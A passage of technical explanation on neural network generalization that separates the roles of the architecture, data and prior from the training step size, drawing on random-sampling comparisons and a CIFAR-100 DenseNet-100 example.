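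All five priors in the table give the same test error, because every sampled model computes almost exactly the function with slope 1. Equal test error is therefore not evidence that two methods reach the same distribution of minimizers. To compare the distributions, we would have to choose a prior in advance and then measure properties such as norm, balance and sharpness in both sets of networks.

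### What each design can attribute to step size

If randomly sampled networks generalize, step size cannot be the reason, because sampling has no steps. Their generalization must come from the architecture, the data and the prior. But sampling cannot show that step size has no effect on trained networks, particularly on tasks too large for random sampling.

Experiments that vary the step size while keeping the architecture and data fixed can detect an effect of the choice of minimum on generalization. With full-batch training from a shared starting point, as in the experiment by Kwag and colleagues, any difference in generalization comes from the step size alone. With SGD, it usually comes from a combination of step size, noise and schedule.

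Both influences can be large in the same network. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1 percent accuracy, DenseNet-100 reached about 40 percent with small steps and 65 percent with large initial steps. The network therefore generalized without large steps, but the training schedule that used them added about 25 percentage points.
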